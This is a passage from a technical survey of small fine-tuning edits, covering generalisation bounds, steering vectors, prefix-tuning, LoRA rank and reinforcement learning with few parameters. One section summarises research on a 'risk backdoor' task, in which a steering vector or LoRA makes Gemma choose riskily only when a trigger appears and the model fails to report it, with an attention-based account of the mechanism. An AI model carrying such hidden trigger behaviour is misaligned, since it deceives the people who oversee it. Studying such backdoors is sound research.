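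The bound is loose partly because the union bound adds up the probabilities as if each edit did well by chance on different samples. Many edits differ only in the last digit of one number and behave almost identically, so they would do well by chance on almost the same samples, but the calculation counts each of them separately.

### What the guarantee assumes

The set of possible edits must not depend on the training problems, so neither can the frozen model, the matrices that the edit can change, or the number and precision of the trainable values. An engineer can tune the learning rate freely, because it only affects which edit training selects from the set. Trying eight sets and keeping the best is also allowed, but it adds 3 bits to the edit's description to specify which set it came from.

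Pretraining can break this assumption without anyone noticing. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included examples similar to GSM8K. If it included the training problems themselves, the frozen weights could already hold their answers, which the 208-bit count would not include.

The training problems must also be independent samples from the same source as the new problems. If half of the 7,500 were light rewordings of the other half, the set would provide less evidence than 7,500 separate problems.

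Finally, the simple derivation assumes that an edited model always gets the same score on a given problem. This is true if the model always picks its most probable token, but most reinforcement learning samples tokens at random, so the same model may get a problem right once and wrong the next time.

### Counting the bits in the edit that training found

The finite-class bound gives every possible edit an equal share of the failure probability δ. We can instead give some edits larger shares, as long as we decide this before looking at the data. Let each edit h have a weight P(h), with weights that add up to no more than 1, and let its share be δ·P(h). Following the same steps as before leads to the bound in Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, where the gap for edit h is at most

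√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

If all 2^B edits have the same weight, this is the finite-class bound again. An edit with a larger weight gets a tighter bound, so it helps to put more weight on the edits that training is likely to find. Wilson stresses that the weights don't have to describe how training works. The bound still holds if the weights are chosen poorly, but it is looser.

A common choice is to give larger weights P(h) to edits h with short descriptions. If a fixed compression scheme encodes h in C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The 2 ln C term comes from marking where the description ends.

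The formula no longer includes the size of the whole set. Suppose an engineer uses full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 128 billion bits to set, and finds an edit that compresses to 208 bits. With 7,500 problems, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 10.3 points. For a method that could only produce 208-bit edits, the limit is 9.9 points, so searching the much larger set raises it by less than half a point.

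Bounds of this kind belong to a family called PAC-Bayes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score is within a certain gap of the measured one. "Bayes" refers to the weights, which act as a prior in Bayesian statistics. The general form covers a range of good edits instead of a single one, which can further reduce the number of bits.

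### Early bounds for language models

In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues used a compression argument to show that when an edit trains d numbers in a random subspace on m examples, the generalisation gap grows in proportion to √(d/m), whatever the size of the frozen model. They point out that the result applies only to models trained inside the subspace, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning.

Leaving out the constants makes this bound look stronger than it is. For the 207-number edit to RoBERTa-Large on the paraphrase task, at 32 bits per number, the finite-class bound allows a gap of 79 points between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new examples. Even a perfect training score would guarantee only 21% accuracy on new examples, which is worse than guessing.

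They also compared RoBERTa-Base at different stages of pretraining, and found that versions with a lower intrinsic dimension had a smaller gap between training and test scores. But this doesn't show that using fewer parameters narrowed the gap. Longer pretraining could have improved the model's features, which would reduce the number of parameters it needed and also help it on new inputs.

The first non-vacuous bounds for large language models came in 2023 and concerned pretraining instead of edits. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, SubLoRA. It adds LoRA matrices to random weights and trains the matrices only within a random subspace. Anyone can then reconstruct the model from just the random seed and a short compressed list of numbers. The bounds beat uniform guessing over the vocabulary,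 but only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text.

In those bounds, each document counted as one sample. Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count tokens instead, even though the tokens in a document aren't independent. This gave them non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. They didn't change pretraining and only reduced the precision of the finished weights. At 2 bits per weight, a model of this size takes up 140 billion bits, more than 3,000 times as many as the rank-1 LoRA in the table above. But the dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, more than eight for each bit. The guarantee covers new next tokens after contexts in the training data, but not entirely new contexts.

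### A bound for reinforcement learning

In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the compression approach to edits trained by RLVR. Their theorem covers a model that samples n answers to each of m training problems. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every possible edit h satisfies

true reward ≥ average measured reward − Δ(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

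Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, so it is 1 when every answer gets a reward of 0 or 1. C is again the size of the compressed edit in bits.

Random sampling is the main obstacle to proving this. The reward for a problem is an average over every answer the model might write, and the probabilities of those answers change with the edit. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by using the Gumbel-max trick, which separates the randomness from the model. Normally, the model turns its token scores into probabilities and then draws a token. The trick gives the same probabilities in a different way:

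1. Divide each token's score by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.
2. Add a random number to each result, drawn from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

We can draw all these random numbers before choosing an edit and treat them as part of the sample, like the problems. Once they are fixed, the problem and the edit determine the answer and its score, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

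Error can then come from two sources. The training problems may be unusually easy for the edited model, or the answers it samples may be better than usual by chance. The second source produces the 1/√n term, which shrinks as more answers are sampled. At 64 answers per problem, this term adds only an eighth to the main penalty.

### Train, distil and round

A bound is useful only if the edit scores well and compresses to very few bits. Zhu and colleagues produced such an edit in three stages, starting from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B.

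First, they trained a rank-64 LoRA with RLVR and used the resulting model as the teacher. They then trained a much smaller TinyLoRA edit, the student, by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for the whole answer.

The TinyLoRA edit has 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total, which would take 63,744 bits at 16 bits each. In the last stage, the researchers rounded every number to one of five values and used a code that uses fewer bits for more common values. They also counted the 80 bits needed to list the five values, and another 4 bits to record which of ten options they had chosen for the number of values.

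The four final edits took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to store. All have the same number of parameters, but the edits for programming and general knowledge are less than half as long as the other two. More than 80% of the parameters in these two shorter edits were rounded to the same value near zero, and the encoding needs very few bits to store such repetitive values.

The table shows how these sizes affect the bound. The penalties come from putting Zhu and colleagues' figures into their formula with δ = 0.05. The total includes the penalty for random answers and another 2.2 points because they estimated accuracy from 4,096 problems instead of the whole dataset.

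| Task | Problems in dataset | Edit size, bits | Main penalty, points | Total penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Text-to-SQL, in which the model turns a question into a database query, has the longest edit but the smallest penalty, because its dataset is five times as large as the others. Without the rounding and coding, the main penalty for mathematics would have been 22 points.

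The totals agree with the reported results, in which the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the unedited model's accuracy in all four domains. The bounds therefore show that the edits improved performance on unseen problems of the same kind, which no earlier bound had done for RLVR on a model this large.

Some of the improvement on text-to-SQL may come from learning the answer format rather than from writing better queries. The unedited model scored only about 5% on this task, where the checker requires answers in a strict format. The bound can't separate these two sources of improvement.

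The datasets were also much larger than training required. Each training run had 200 steps with 64 problems per step, so it used at most 12,800 problems, but the bound for mathematics counts all 456,285. The theorem allows this because it covers every edit, including one chosen by looking at only a small part of the sample. If the dataset had contained only 12,800 problems, the main penalty for mathematics would have been about 46 points. Someone with a few thousand training problems can't expect guarantees like those in the table from edits of this size.

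### Searching with a large edit and keeping a small one

When Zhu and colleagues trained the small edit directly by RLVR instead of distilling it from a teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average. In mathematics, distillation also gave 10% higher training rewards than direct RLVR for the same number of steps. The small edit had the same trainable values in both cases, so direct RLVR missed better settings that were available to it.

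The bound still applies when a small student is trained from a larger teacher, because it depends only on the final edit's size and measured accuracy. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the capacity used during the search from the capacity counted in the bound. Their teachers were on average 14,796 times larger than the students after compression, and the students kept 84 to 97% of the teachers' accuracy.

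The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching in a larger space, because distillation also gave the student feedback on every token. A small teacher with the same accuracy, if one could be trained, might have worked just as well. The experiment does show that restricting an edit from the start of training can produce a worse small edit than training a large one and compressing it later.

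The final edit still had to be very small. With rank-1 LoRA as the student on the 4-billion-parameter model, the bounds were vacuous at every level of rounding. Rank-1 LoRA on a 2-billion-parameter version gave bounds slightly above random guessing, but below that smaller model's performance without any edit.

### Large networks that generalise anyway

Wilson goes further and argues that restricting the set of possible models is unnecessary. A very flexible model can generalise if training favours simple solutions among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on what the model can represent.

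His running example is a polynomial, a sum of terms such as x, x² and x³. Wild curves can be prevented by allowing only low powers, or by allowing high powers with a penalty that grows with the power, so that the fit uses them only when needed to match the data. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, across three problems and different amounts of data.

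Some models acquire such a preference without an explicit penalty. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fit polynomials to noisy points on a smooth curve. With few terms, the fit is too crude. As they add terms, the error on new points falls, rises to a peak when there are as many terms as points, then falls again. This pattern is known as double descent.

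Beyond the peak, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the points. Gradient descent that starts with every coefficient at zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the form Lavie and colleagues use, high-degree terms need larger coefficients to have the same effect as low-degree ones. The low-degree terms therefore capture the broad shape, while the high-degree terms contribute little and mostly fit the noise.

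Full fine-tuning could have a similar bias, because it starts at zero change from the original weights. But the mathematical result is for linear regression and may not hold for large transformers. The stronger evidence is that fully fine-tuned models often do well on new problems, as the Qwen model trained on 8,523 mathematics problems did.

This is a good objection to counting the possible edits, but not to compression bounds. Wilson himself uses the countable form of the bound to explain why flexible models generalise. A large network can fit either random or real labels, but it needs a much longer description to fit the random ones. The digit classifier of Li and colleagues needed about 250 times as many numbers for random labels as for real ones. The set of possible networks is the same in both cases, but the bound is much better for the solution to the real task.

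Compression bounds can't show that a large edit generalises badly. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of an edit, so researchers have to use whatever compression they can devise. For the 8,523 mathematics problems, they would have to compress the full fine-tuning update to about 3 kilobytes before the bound ruled anything out. If they failed, the update might contain a lot of accidental detail, or the compression method might just be poor. In either case, the bound would be vacuous, and the edited model could still perform excellently.

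### When the new problems are different

A short edit can still encode the wrong rule. Suppose every training problem has a whole-number answer, and the edit makes the model round its results. Rounding takes very little information to specify and does no harm on new problems from the same source. It would fail on problems with fractional answers, and the bound does not cover those because they come from a different distribution. Zhu and colleagues state this as a limitation of their main theorem.

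They offer a second theorem for cases where someone can collect problems from the new distribution and check the answers. The edit must already be fixed, without any use of these problems. With m′ problems and n′ sampled answers to each, the penalty becomes

Δ(1 + 1/√n′) · √[ln(2/δ) / 2m′].

The penalty no longer depends on the size of the edit, because there is only one edit to test and so no need for a union bound over all the edits training might have chosen. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 2.4 points, whether the edit contains 13 numbers or 8 billion.

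The same argument applies to fresh problems from the original distribution. In the RLVR experiments, testing on held-out problems from that distribution would have given a tighter guarantee than the compression bound in all four domains. A compression bound is more useful when there are too few checked problems to set any aside, but with so little data it gives a meaningful guarantee only for a very short edit.

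Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four edits on the other three domains. All 12 guaranteed accuracies were better than guessing, and nine were above the unedited model's accuracy. The mathematics edit transferred best, with a guaranteed gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. Both tasks require the final answer in the same kind of marked box, so this gain may again come partly from learning the format. With the text-to-SQL edit, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the unedited model's accuracy. The two edits are almost the same length, at 7,726 and 7,987 bits, so description length can't explain why one transferred so much better.

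## What can one added vector change, and what needs a larger edit?

Within a single layer, an added vector shifts every input by the same amount, while a rank-1 weight update can make the layer treat some inputs differently from others. The two edits therefore differ in expressivity, the range of input-to-output changes that a form of edit can produce. Even edits with the same number of trainable parameters can differ greatly in expressivity. In practice, a single vector can still produce conditional behaviour across the whole model, because later layers can respond to the constant shift differently depending on the input.

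### A constant vector and a rank-1 update

Take a layer that computes Wx + b. Adding a vector v to its output gives

Wx + b + v = Wx + (b + v),

which is the same layer with a different bias. Adding v to the input instead gives W(x + v) + b = Wx + (b + Wv), which again changes only the bias. Neither shift depends on x.

With a rank-1 update, the output becomes

(W + BA)x + b = Wx + b + B(Ax).

The shift is still along one direction, B, but its size now depends on how well the input x matches A. If x is at right angles to A, the edit has no effect.

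Suppose a layer works with vectors of two numbers. The first is 1 for a medical question and 0 for any other. The model recommends seeing a doctor when the second is above 0.5. The layer passes its input through unchanged. We want an edit that adds this recommendation only to answers to medical questions.

| Edit | Medical question | Cooking question |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Vector v = (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
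| Rank-1 update, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Adding any vector (v₁, v₂) makes the second number v₂ for both questions, so the model recommends a doctor for both or for neither. The rank-1 update lets the model recommend a doctor for one question and not the other, but it takes four numbers to specify instead of two.

Rank-1 ReFT can add either a constant vector or a fixed direction scaled by an amount that depends on the hidden state h. Its formula, h + Pᵀ(Mh + b − Ph), adds the direction Pᵀ multiplied by the number (M − P)h + b. If M equals P, this number is always b, so the added vector is constant. Rank-1 ReFT can therefore reproduce any steering vector at its layer, but it has about twice as many parameters as a steering vector.

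### How later layers make a constant shift conditional

Adding the vector (0, 1) in the example moves the medical question to (1, 1) and the cooking question to (0, 1). Suppose the next layer has a neuron that computes max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1), where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers it receives. The edit raises this neuron's output from 0 to 1 for the medical question and leaves it at 0 for the cooking question. If the recommendation depends on this neuron, the constant vector produces the behaviour we wanted.

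The vector works only because the frozen model already had a neuron that combines the two numbers in a useful way, and this provides the condition. The rank-1 update doesn't need such a neuron because it supplies the condition itself.

Attention can have a similar effect. The score that token i gives to token j is hᵢᵀHhⱼ, where H combines the query and key matrices. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. If we add v to every token, the score becomes

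(hᵢ + v)ᵀH(hⱼ + v) = hᵢᵀHhⱼ + vᵀHhⱼ + (hᵢᵀHv + vᵀHv).

The terms in brackets are the same for every j, and softmax gives the same weights when all scores rise by the same amount, so these terms have no effect. The term vᵀHhⱼ does have an effect, because it raises the weight on some tokens and lowers it on others according to their content. A constant vector can therefore direct attention towards a particular word wherever it appears. It leaves hᵢᵀHhⱼ alone, so it can't teach this layer a new rule about which kinds of token should attend to which others. (This calculation ignores word order and the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer.)

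### What trained prefixes can't do

Prefix-tuning, from *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), extends prompt tuning by adding trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what this can change in one attention layer. With a prefix of one vector s, the output for a token is

a·W_V s + (1 − a)·t,

where t is the original output, W_V is the value matrix and a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. If a token originally gave two earlier tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2. Their ratio is unchanged. The prefix pulls every output towards the same vector, W_V s, and the input affects only how far.

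One experiment used a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning with one vector scored 0% on the same task, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

A prefix worked much better when the model already had the skill. Another small model, trained on a mixture of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2), scored 22 to 25% on each when given no indication of which task to do. A one-vector prefix for any of the tasks raised the score on that task to at least 90%. With a prefix of 12 vectors, a deeper model trained on the same mixture could also learn to sort upwards and then add 1, with 93% accuracy. It scored only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times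 it appears.

On the counting task, a rank-1 LoRA on a four-layer model scored 92%, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%, so the prefix didn't fail just because it had too few parameters. Like the prefix, the LoRA left the attention matrices unchanged. It edited only the MLP matrices, so it must have worked by changing the vectors that later attention layers received.

A prefix can also affect later attention layers, but Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is limited. In a simplified model with two attention layers and nothing between them, each term the prefix adds to the second layer's attention scores depends on the content of at most one of the two tokens being compared, much as with an added vector. Full fine-tuning can change how the score depends on both tokens together. Petrov and colleagues tested mostly toy models and leave open how far these limits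 apply to large pretrained models.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its pretraining data, and a prompt as evidence that conditions its predictions. On this view, even the best prompt is not enough for some target tasks, which require a change to the weights.

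These limits weaken if the prefix can be very long. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that trained input vectors can make even a one-layer attention model with random weights approximate any of a broad class of continuous functions. The prefix acts as a lookup table in which each vector stores one example of the function, and attention averages the stored answers, giving more weight to examples close to the input.

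Such a table can need many vectors. If the function is reasonably smooth and the inputs vary in d independent ways, Hsu and Lai's error with n vectors shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2 + d)). Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors when d is 1, but 64 times as many when d is 10. Ordinary training may also fail to find such a table. The table only works if different inputs attend to different prefix vectors, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, almost every input divided its attention among the vectors in the same way. This fits the low storage that Tan and colleagues measured for prompt tuning. In the experiments in *Prefix-Tuning*, results improved up to 200 vectors for summarising text and 10 for describing data tables, then got slightly worse.

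### How much rank an arbitrary change needs

LoRA can in principle turn a frozen network into any other network of the same size or smaller, if the rank is high enough. Zeng and Lee (2023) calculated the required rank in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*.

They begin with a network of L layers, each of which only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network equals one matrix, the product of its layers. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and this product. Ranks add up across layers, so rank-R updates to every layer can correct the RL strongest directions in E, and the remaining error is the strength of the next strongest direction. For example, rank-1 updates to 32 layers can correct 32 directions. To match the target exactly, R must be at least rank(E)/L, rounded up.

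For networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a sufficient rank is

width × (target depth ÷ frozen depth).

The proof uses biases large enough to keep every input to ReLU positive, so ReLU does nothing and groups of layers behave like single matrices again. This construction works even if the frozen weights are random. For a frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 and a one-layer target of the same width, the required rank is 128. The LoRA matrices then hold 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the target's weight matrix.

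Retraining every layer except the first would change 520 million weights in the same network, but Zeng and Lee prove that this almost never reproduces a one-layer target if the frozen weights are random. The first layer can discard information that later layers cannot recover. An edit with 15 times as many parameters can therefore be less able to reproduce the target because it leaves the first layer unchanged.

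A LoRA update with a rank of half the model's width is enough for a transformer to match a target of the same size. At a width of 4,096, that rank is 2,048, and the update to a square matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself. LoRA therefore saves no parameters per matrix when the target is arbitrary, but it saves many when the target is close to the frozen model, because the required rank depends on the gap between them.

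The theorems assume that the biases are trainable and that certain matrices are invertible, which random matrices almost always are. The transformer result also leaves out skip connections, the steps that add each part's output back into the residual stream. The theorems show only that a suitable edit exists, not that training will find it or that the edit will generalise. The rank they give isn't always necessary. In small ReLU networks, ordinary training at low ranks got closer to the target than the edits constructed in the proof.

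### Where to add the vector

In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an informal analysis from November 2025, Adila and Cooper asked where in a transformer layer an activation edit can best imitate fine-tuning. They considered three kinds of edit: a constant vector, a linear function of the activations, and the output of a small nonlinear network.

In Llama-type models, the MLP ends by multiplying an inner vector m by the down matrix W_d. An edit before the MLP can imitate some changes to the gate and up matrices. But its effect on the MLP's output has to pass through W_d, so it can't push that output in a direction that the original W_d never produces, whereas fine-tuning W_d can.

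An edit just after the MLP doesn't have this problem, and with enough flexibility it could reproduce any change to the MLP's output. It still misses changes that reach the end of the layer through the skip connection. Adila and Cooper estimate that it covers about 40% to 70% of what fine-tuning changes in a layer's output. They recommend adding the vector after the skip connection, where the edit can use everything the layer has computed.

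They give an extreme case in which W_d is zero, so the MLP outputs zero for every input. An edit that depends only on this output must add the same vector every time, whatever its formula. An edit after the skip connection still receives information about the text, so the vector it adds can vary with the text.

If the vector could depend on the input in any way, steering would have no limit of this kind. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's would reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly. But that vector is hard to compute with a small formula. When Adila and Cooper replaced these ideal vectors with the best linear approximation to them, the result was about as far from the fine-tuned model as ReFT was, or further.

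They also directly trained edits after the skip connection. In models with 1 billion parameters, linear edits beat ReFT at a similar parameter count, and in a few cases beat LoRA at the same rank. These edits trained 0.04% of the parameters, compared with 0.45% for LoRA. The linear version did better than the more flexible nonlinear one on these tasks at this scale. They say the order mostly reverses at 4 billion parameters, but the post has a placeholder where those results should be.

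### Out-of-context reasoning

Many useful changes may need only one direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues studied cases where a model uses facts that its fine-tuning data imply but never state. They trained edits to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on four tasks.

| Task | Training data | Test | Where they added the vector |
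|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices that are always risky, or always safe | Describing its own attitude to risk | Last token before the answer |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a codenamed city to other cities | Naming the city and answering questions about it | Codename |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a codenamed function | Describing the function in words and code | Codename |
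| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Reporting that it has a backdoor | Last token before the answer |

On the three tasks without a backdoor, trained vectors matched or beat rank-64 LoRA edits to the MLPs on the test questions. The paper shows these accuracies in a bar chart and doesn't list the numbers.

Part of the vectors' success comes from how Wang and colleagues set up the comparison. On the functions and locations tasks, LoRA on all layers had negligible test accuracy. LoRA on one well-chosen layer did much better, probably because it overfitted less, so it is the fairer comparison. For these two tasks, the researchers also chose where the vector applied, adding it only at the codename, whereas a LoRA acts on every token and has to learn when to have an effect.

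The LoRA edits behaved much like steering vectors. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that a single-layer LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. Almost all of these vectors lay along one line, although a rank-64 update can add vectors in 64 independent directions. They extracted this direction and used it as a constant vector. On the functions task, the constant vector matched LoRA in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well, so the LoRA wasn't exactly equivalent to a constant vector.

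They suggest that the model already represents concepts such as caution or a particular city, and that both kinds of edit move its activations towards the right concept. The vector isn't unique, though, since training with different random seeds gave vectors pointing in quite different directions. These vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the activations for the real name minus those for the codename.

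In the backdoor task, the model must behave differently when the trigger is present. Both a constant vector and LoRA made the right choice on nearly 100% of new examples of the kind used in training. A vector can therefore produce conditional behaviour, which should be hard for a constant edit. The vector and LoRA both did poorly when asked to report the backdoor, scoring below the unedited model. Because LoRA failed at this too, the task can't show whether any out-of-context reasoning needs more than a vector.

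Wang and colleagues explain the conditional behaviour through attention. The vector changes the last token's queries to match the trigger, so attention brings in information from the trigger that favours the risky choice. This effect comes from the vᵀHhⱼ term. When the researchers replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those from the unedited model, the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

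### Vectors that depend on the input

If the frozen model doesn't supply the right condition, a small network can compute a different vector for each input. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues did this in *Learning to Steer* (2025) for LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Their network has two layers with a hidden size of 100. For a model width of 4,096, it would contain about 823,000 numbers, about 200 times as many as one vector.

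In one experiment, the model was meant to refuse harmful requests but recommend an expert for legal, financial and health questions. A single vector based on refusals cut the average unsafe score from 0.276 to 0.089, but raised the share of expert recommendations only from 25.0% to 27.6%. Averaging vectors for both behaviours gave an unsafe score of 0.161 and 32.9% expert recommendations. The small network did best on both measures, with 0.082 and 39.5%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/76, so there were probably 76 test questions, and the small network's lead over the averaged vector on expert recommendations may be only five answers.

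The network had a clearer advantage on questions about whether an object was in a picture. On the easiest of three sets, accuracy was 84.1% without steering, 83.5% with one average vector and 87.7% with the network. The right answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so a vector that pushes towards the right answer must point in different directions for different questions. Averaging these vectors probably cancels much of their effect.

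*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger network. It takes a written instruction, such as one to use C++ syntax, and outputs a vector to add to the frozen model's activations. The largest version has 0.998 times as many parameters as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model it steers, which makes it about a million times larger than the vector it produces.

Sun and colleagues trained three versions on up to 16,000 instructions. One takes only the instruction as input, one also takes the text of the user's question, and one takes the frozen model's activations for that question. The table shows scores out of 2 on new questions with instructions from the training set. Each score combines ratings for answering the question, following the instruction and fluency.

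| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained direction per instruction (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and question | 0.547 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and activations | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On the smaller model, a billion-parameter network that takes only the instruction as input does no better than separately trained directions. The score rises sharply when the vector can depend on the model's activations. Sun and colleagues gave the activation-dependent version fewer layers to keep all versions about the same size, so its advantage comes from its input, not extra parameters. The same OpenAI model generated the training answers and scored the results, which may favour methods that imitate its style.

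For instructions outside the training set, the third version scored 0.608 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for a written prompt. The size of the edit is harder to define here. HyperSteer's parameters were fixed before anyone chose the new instruction, so they can count as part of the frozen setup, like TinyLoRA's random matrices. The description length of the edit is then only the length of the instruction. For an instruction in the training set, HyperSteer may have stored what it learned about that instruction in its weights, so a fair count has to include them.

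## How few trained parameters are enough to learn a task?

When a model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, training a few hundred parameters can produce most of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and in one experiment training just 13 produced a large improvement. Supervised fine-tuning seems to need far more, often millions. This may be partly because rewards contain much less information than written answers. But the models could already solve many of the problems before training, and some had probably seen the test questions, so the smallest figures may not hold for other models and tasks.

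### Where low ranks fall behind

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For supervised fine-tuning, it used one pass through Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and through part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. It measured average loss rather than test scores. It repeated every run at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the best. This mattered because the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

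High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at the same pace. Low-rank edits kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. After that, their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

The company's explanation is that the small edits run out of capacity. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it, usually about one bit per token. LoRA can store two bits per parameter, so a rank-1 edit with 3 million parameters could hold about 6 million bits, or roughly 6,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Learning a general skill should take less capacity than memorising every answer, but the company doesn't say how much less.

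LoRA can also fall short for reasons other than size. An edit to the attention matrices at rank 256 did worse than an edit to the MLP matrices at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. In some settings, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help. This is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix.

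### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

Thinking Machines used Llama-3.1-8B rather than Qwen for reinforcement learning, because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its performance at mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

The model writes several answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The right answer gets an "advantage" of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, so training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version of this method, also divides the advantages by their standard deviation.

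Rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, within the noise in the results. On DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, Qwen3-8B learned at almost the same pace with every size of edit. Its written reasoning also grew longer in the same way across edit sizes, with more backtracking and checking.

The company had expected this from estimating how many bits of information each answer provides. For one answer, the update to the model is S × A, where A is the advantage and S is the change that would make the answer more likely. S depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so any information in the update about which answers are right must come from A. With rewards of 1 or 0, that is at most about one bit per answer.

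The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. The reward for each answer supplied at most one bit, so the total was at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on this model has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. The same calculation for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives at most 5.3 million bits (10,400 steps × 32 problems × 16 answers). The company that ran the MATH experiment predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but doesn't report trying it.

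A reward often carries less than one bit of information. If a model is right 90% of the time, each reward carries 0.47 bits on average, and a model that is never right learns nothing. The one-bit limit may apply only to this family of algorithms, and it covers only information about the reward. The answers that the model samples contain many more bits, and training can store some of those too.

### Thirteen numbers

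For the smallest edits, Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA, which trains only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ in the formula

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V are the same frozen parts as in LoRA-XS, and the P matrices are random. The main experiments kept the two strongest directions from each frozen matrix (r = 2), so an edit with a single coefficient can only scale one random mixture of them. Keeping more than two directions made the results worse, although it added no trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues suspect that the extra directions made good coefficients harder to find.

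A model with n layers, m edited matrices per layer and u trained numbers per matrix needs n × m × u numbers, divided by the number of matrices that share each set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one number per matrix comes to 196. If up to 16 matrices share each number, the total falls to 13. A shared number can still have a different effect in each matrix, because each matrix has its own strongest directions. But sharing has a drawback, and the researchers advise cutting down to one number per matrix before making matrices share.

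They trained this model with GRPO for three passes over the 7,500 GSM8K problems, sampling four answers per problem in each pass. They tried seven learning rates for each size of edit and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Numbers trained | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

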